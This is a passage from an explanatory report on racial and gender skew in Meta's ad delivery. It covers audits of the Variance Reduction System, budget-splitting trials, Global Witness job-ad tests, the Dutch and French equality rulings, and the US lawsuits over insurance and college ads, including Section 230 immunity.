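The effect on race is large and consistent, though the researchers had to estimate the baseline. They could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average audience of all the ads they had run with the VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This could make the system look more effective than it is, since results tend to lie close to their own average. But the estimate is probably close to the truth, because among the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts, about 43% were Black and 45% were men.

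The system did much less for ads labeled as job or credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product ad, which they expected to reach mostly Black women:

| Label | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

With a baseline of 42%, the job and credit versions had a variance of roughly 13% to 18%. Meta is free to apply looser standards to these ads because the settlement's targets cover only housing, and Meta has not published any other targets. A single hair product ad can't show how well the system works for real job ads, but the result suggests that Meta's voluntary extension may not give advertisers and job seekers the same protection as the housing version.

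### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. An ordinary campaign buys the views that Meta's software predicts will give the best results for the money. To balance an audience, the VRS replaces some of those views with others. Advertisers currently pay the extra cost, though Meta could absorb part of it.

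The two copies of each ad went to different voters so they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore have differed within a pair, but it should roughly even out over 36 pairs. A bigger limitation is that the campaigns ran for only 24 hours. The VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so the test doesn't show what it would cost over a month.

Some of the equality came from showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. Suppose an ad reaches 600 Black users and 400 white users from a pool with equal numbers of each. A system could balance the audience by reaching 500 of each group or by reaching only 350 of each. The second option is an example of leveling down, because it leaves both groups worse off than before.

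Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in six pairs of the hair product ad. Both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS in four pairs, which included all three comparisons of men and women and one of the three comparisons of Black and white users. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of the ad and the other did not gain a similar amount. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men and said it did not change their conclusions. They looked for leveling down only with this one ad, so four out of six is not an estimate of how often it happens to housing ads.

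How much a smaller audience matters depends on what the ad offers. If a landlord has one apartment, only one household can rent it, and a smaller but more balanced audience may give people a fairer chance. If an ad offers something everyone who sees it could use, such as advice on improving a credit score, each person who no longer sees it misses out on that help.

### Loopholes in the settlement

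Meta can meet the settlement's targets without showing an ad to more people, because the targets are based on views. If an ad's eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman produces a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting how many people in each group saw the ad at least once.

The targets also give an ad with 1,000 views the same weight as one with a million. To see how much this could matter, the researchers used about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 and received 1.3 billion views in total. They calculated how many of those views the system would not cover if Meta let the largest ads miss the targets.

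| Ads allowed to miss the target | Views affected, if ads are chosen at random | Views affected, if the largest ads are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% variance) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% variance) | 39% | 90.3% |

These figures show what the settlement permits, and there is no evidence that Meta exempts large ads. Meta's explanation suggests that small ads are more likely to miss the targets, because the VRS has fewer chances to correct their delivery. The coverage targets fit that explanation, since they are higher for ads with more views. Separate targets for small and large campaigns, as the researchers propose, would settle whether large ads are exempt, and would require little change from Meta if it already treats them alike.

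### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method called budget splitting. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. They made this comparison 36 times, with the same six ads. In the great majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black, white, male and female users than the VRS campaign did, and at a lower cost per person.

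This is good evidence that at least part of the VRS's cost comes from its design and could be avoided. Budget splitting is also much easier to explain to advertisers than a system that secretly changes bids. But it equalizes spending rather than views, so it won't fully balance an audience when one group costs more to reach.

Employers and landlords can't adopt the method themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target these ads by sex and doesn't offer race as a targeting option. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the same estimates of race as the VRS. This would probably not be difficult, because Meta already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically.

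The experiment compared budget splitting with the VRS but didn't show what splitting costs compared with leaving the ad alone. The best evidence on that comes from the state agency that used Google Search ads to promote its services for small businesses.

### A state agency's trial on Google

The agency had been running two campaigns, one set to maximize clicks and the other to maximize "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links within its website. Only the click campaign consistently favored men. Corpus and Koenecke suggest this was because men clicked on the ad more often, so showing it to them produced more clicks.

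Google could not infer the sex of some users in the trial, and it lets advertisers target these "unknown" users only together with men or women. In January and February 2025, the agency therefore alternated between two arrangements. In one, it ran a campaign for women alongside another for men and unknown users. In the other, it ran a campaign for men alongside another for women and unknown users. Each sex got half the budget.

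The table shows men's share of views among users whose sex Google had labeled. The agency wanted 50%.

| Campaign's goal | Original campaign | Split, including unknown users | Split, one sex at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke recommend the version with unknown users as a compromise between cost and balance, but it barely changed who saw the click campaign. The drop from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error, and they estimate that over the whole original campaign it would have added only about 400 ad deliveries to women. Targeting one sex at a time would have added more than 4,000, but it excluded unknown users and gave the conversion campaign a new skew toward men.

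Splitting had a clearer effect on spending. In the click campaign, men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2% with unknown users included and to 49.9% with them excluded. Even with unknown users excluded, men received more than half the views because women cost more to reach. An agency that wants equal views would have to keep moving money toward the more expensive group as results come in.

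Both kinds of splitting also cost more per view than the original campaigns, although including unknown users reduced the extra cost. Budget splitting may still be cheaper than the VRS. The comparison with the original campaigns is rough, because they ran for 31 weeks in 2024 and the split ones ran for six weeks the following winter. Prices and searches may have changed, and Google's software needs time to learn how to deliver a new campaign.

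Splitting the budget lets an advertiser decide what counts as a fair audience, whereas the VRS always steers delivery toward the mix of people who could have seen the ad. A public agency might instead want to match the state's population, or to make sure enough Spanish speakers learn about a benefit.

### Does the system still run?

Court oversight of Meta under the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have said publicly whether the VRS has kept running since then. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, dates from January 2025, and the last review it lists is from late 2024.

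The older targeting restrictions were still in force shortly before the deadline. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide updated in May 2026, bars advertisers from using Lookalike Audiences or choosing an audience by age, sex or ZIP code for American housing, job and financial ads. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of changes to its advertising software, shows no change to these rules between the end of June and early November. But neither document mentions the VRS, and Meta could switch it off without changing anything advertisers see.

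Researchers could find out by repeating the paired experiment. They would need new voter lists to test for race, because they infer each viewer's race from the media region where that person saw the ad, and Meta replaced those regions with a different set in June 2026.

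## Later legal cases on Facebook's ad delivery

Meta's VRS covers only housing, job and credit ads in the United States. It does not cover job ads in other countries or American ads for insurance or colleges. Equality bodies in Europe and courts in the United States have since taken up complaints about both kinds of ads.

### Test ads in six countries

Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, first tested Facebook's job ads in the United Kingdom in 2021. It asked Facebook to explain the results, got no explanation and complained to the British regulators for equality and data protection. It then tested ads in France, the Netherlands, India, Ireland and South Africa, and again in the UK.

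Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group ran ads for real vacancies and told Facebook to show them only to adults who lived in the country where the ads ran or had recently been there. Facebook also makes advertisers choose an objective, and Global Witness chose the one that sends ads to the people Facebook considers most likely to click on the link. In France and the Netherlands, the ads ran over two-day periods between February and April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

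| Where | Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| All six countries | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| All six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| India | Psychologist | 39% women |

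The 2021 figures come from Global Witness, and the Dutch figures come from Ekklesia, a British news and comment site. In France, about nine in ten people who saw the mechanic ad were men, and about nine in ten who saw the preschool teacher ad were women.

A general difference in the price of reaching men and women can't explain these results. If women cost more to reach, both the mechanic ad and the teacher ad should have skewed toward men. The ads may not all have run at the same time, as they would in a paired audit, but a change in who was online is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

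The percentages alone don't show that Facebook is "not just replicating, but exacerbating" the biases in society, as Global Witness worries. If 95% of a country's mechanics are men, an audience that is 91% male is slightly more balanced than the occupation. The tests also compared jobs that need different training, so they can't rule out that more men than women were qualified to be mechanics. The comparison of Domino's and Instacart drivers largely avoided this problem because the two jobs need similar qualifications.

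### The Dutch decision

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under equal treatment law. On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users.

The first issue was whether equal treatment law applied to Meta, which was not itself hiring mechanics. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the two groups, the institute held that offering job ads on Facebook is a "service" and that service providers must not discriminate by gender. The groups therefore didn't have to show that Meta was an employer or an employer's agent, as Derek Mobley has had to argue about Workday.

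The burden of proof then did much of the work, because outsiders can't inspect Meta's algorithm. The institute reasoned in three steps:

1. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, so Meta had to refute it.
2. Meta accepted that a user's gender can be one of the algorithm's data points. In a passage quoted by Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute noted that Meta "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping".
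3. Meta had a duty of care to monitor how much stereotyping its algorithm produced and to neutralize it, and had not shown that it did so.

A company accused of indirect discrimination in Europe can also try to justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The lawyers write that Meta failed to refute the presumption of discrimination, but they don't mention the institute considering and rejecting any justification. Meta's main public answer was that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. This doesn't address the complaint, because Global Witness hadn't targeted its ads by gender either, and the audiences were still lopsided.

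The institute did not establish how the algorithm chose its audiences, so the decision adds little to what is known about the cause of the skew. It found only that Meta had not dispelled the suspicion of discrimination. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* points to the way the algorithm learns from users' clicks. This explanation is plausible and would fit the claim that bias reflects society, but the complainants did not have to prove it to win.

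The complaint also covered age, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. Neither the law firm's summary of the decision nor MediaLaws reports what the institute concluded about age, and both describe only evidence about gender.

The institute told Meta to revise its algorithm, but the institute's decisions are not legally binding. A Dutch court hearing the dispute would have to consider the institute's findings but could reach a different conclusion. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specializes in AI, told Dotto that the decision could lead to a fine from the data protection regulator or an order to change the algorithm. Global Witness had asked the data protection authorities in both countries to examine whether Meta processes users' data fairly and lawfully.

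Meta declined to comment on the decision. The company would have trouble arguing that monitoring is impossible, since the VRS already measures and adjusts the audiences of American job ads. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called it "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes worldwide.

### The French decision

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint that Global Witness prepared with the Fondation des Femmes, a women's rights organization. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

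Both bodies called this indirect discrimination, though it may be direct if the algorithm uses a person's recorded gender to decide whether to show an ad. In that case the practice is not obviously neutral, and the French wording would fit a finding of direct discrimination just as well. European law gives companies much less room to justify direct discrimination, but neither body needed to decide which kind this was, since Meta lost even under the more lenient category.

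The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure their job ads do not discriminate, and gave them three months, Reuters reported. The decision is not legally binding. Meta rejected it on 4 November and said it was assessing its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

The three months ran out in January 2026. Neither Meta nor the Défenseur appears to have announced what happened then, and there has been no public sign of a court case or fine based on either European decision. Meta also does not appear to have announced a European version of the VRS.

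### Insurance ads in California

American courts can issue binding orders, but neither of the two main cases about ads outside the VRS is close to producing one. In 2020 Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old California woman who had been interested in finding insurance through Facebook, brought a class action against the company, alleging that it did not give women and older people equal access to insurance ads.

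Liapes sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to treat customers equally. A trial court dismissed the case, but a state appeals court reversed the dismissal on 21 September 2023 in an opinion by Justice Rodríguez.

The appeals court had to decide whether not seeing an ad can harm someone. It held that Liapes had lost information about opportunities she was ready and able to pursue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue* adds that the court held Meta itself responsible, not just the advertisers, because Meta approves and sends ads it knows carry age or gender restrictions.

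The court also found that tools such as Lookalike Audiences "are not facially neutral", which allowed a claim of intentional discrimination. Liapes had a stronger argument on intent than the applicants suing Workday, because she alleged that Facebook directly used age and gender to decide who saw an ad.

Her case tests ad delivery less directly, however. Some of the insurers had allegedly chosen to exclude women or older people, so a court could hold Meta liable for helping them without deciding whether Meta's own choice of audience was unlawful. The ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta Can't Evade Liability* describes both kinds of claim, one about Meta's tools and the other about aiding discrimination by advertisers. The September 2023 opinion appears to be the latest reported ruling, and it decided only that the case could proceed.

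### College ads in Washington, D.C.

On 11 February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in the local court of the District of Columbia over ad delivery alone. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads toward Black users and that public college ads go disproportionately to white users. Imana and colleagues had found the same pattern in their audit of college ads.

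On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she accepted two legal theories, both based on the District's consumer protection law.

The first is discrimination. The District's Human Rights Act forbids any "place of public accommodation" from denying people equal enjoyment of its services because of race. That term covers free services and services with no physical premises, so it can include Facebook and Instagram. Much as in the Dutch decision, the court treated personalized advertising as a service to the user. Williams called the center's claim an "archetypal" allegation under the act. A business that breaks the act in its dealings with consumers may also break consumer protection law.

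The center named the delivery algorithm as the practice at fault in its disparate-impact claim, and Williams found that enough at this stage of the case. The claim should be easier to prove than the applicants' claim against Workday, because the complaint says Meta acts alone in delivering ads, while Workday argues that hundreds of employers each configured its software differently.

The second theory is deception. Meta tells users that it shows them the ads most relevant and valuable to them, but the center alleges that Meta chooses college ads partly by race and doesn't disclose this. The center does not have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. Winning on this theory might not change the algorithm, because Meta could respond with a clearer notice instead.

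Meta objected that the complaint gave no facts about how many Black users in the District, if any, had received such ads. Williams treated this as a question about the merits, to be decided later. The objection is reasonable, because Imana and colleagues ran their ads in North Carolina and used a handful of colleges. The center will probably need Meta's delivery records to show that the pattern holds in the District and how many people it affects. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

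### Whether group averages can justify delivery

Meta's usual defense is that people see the ads most relevant to them. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) responds by citing *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 railroad case. The railroad had argued that few Black passengers wanted the service. The Supreme Court said the railroad couldn't justify denying a passenger service on the grounds that "on the average, persons like him are served". Brody, a lawyer who led the team that developed the college ads case, argues that a platform likewise can't withhold an ad from a Black user because Black users as a group are less likely to click on it.

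The comparison works well only if Meta's software bases its predictions about users on their race or proxies for it, rather than on what each person has read and clicked on. Outside audits could not determine which it does, but a lawsuit might, if the center can obtain internal records about how the software makes its predictions.

The harm also differs, because a railroad passenger knew that the company had refused a service, whereas a Facebook user doesn't know that the ad exists. The user can still apply to the public college, so the exclusion is less complete, but can't ask for the ad or complain about not seeing it. Brody finds a closer precedent in two cases from 1968, in which the Federal Trade Commission held that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants.

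Brody argues more broadly that states can use consumer protection law to challenge algorithmic discrimination while the federal government retreats from civil rights enforcement. Unfair-practice claims have a different legal test from disparate-impact claims, so they might survive even if courts narrowed disparate-impact law.

### Platform immunity

In both American cases Meta relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which no provider of an online service can be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. Meta argued that it was also immune from claims about ads, because advertisers write them.

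The defense failed both times, for different reasons. In California, the trial court accepted it, but the appeals court reversed that decision. The Verge Today's *Facebook biased ad algorithm aclu court* mentions that the court saw similarities with Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home. Roommates.com had lost its immunity because it required users to answer questions about traits such as sex. By this reasoning, a platform that helps make content unlawful is partly its author. The argument fits tools that ask advertisers to choose an age range or gender.

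This approach suits the college ads less well, because an ad for a college is not unlawful. Williams instead asked where the harm came from. She held that Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for harms that originate in particular third-party content, and that the center objected to Meta's steering of the ads, not to the ads themselves. It did not matter that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the advertisers' ads.

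Meta's best reply is that choosing who sees something is part of publishing it. A magazine editor who accepts an ad decides, in effect, which readers will see it, and a platform can't show every ad to everyone. If every claim about distribution fell outside Section 230, plaintiffs could avoid its immunity by suing over how a platform spread a post instead of what the post said.

Williams's approach handles many such cases sensibly. It distinguishes a suit over the spread of a libel, where the harm originates in what the libel says, from a suit over the racial pattern in who sees an ordinary college ad, where the harm originates in how the ad is distributed. The line will be harder to draw when content and distribution both contribute to the harm.

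Her ruling on immunity is also not a strong precedent. She took the central rule from another judge of the same court, who had applied it in the District's own 2024 case against Meta, and neither side asked her to depart from it. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had decided the question, so Meta could still win this point on appeal.
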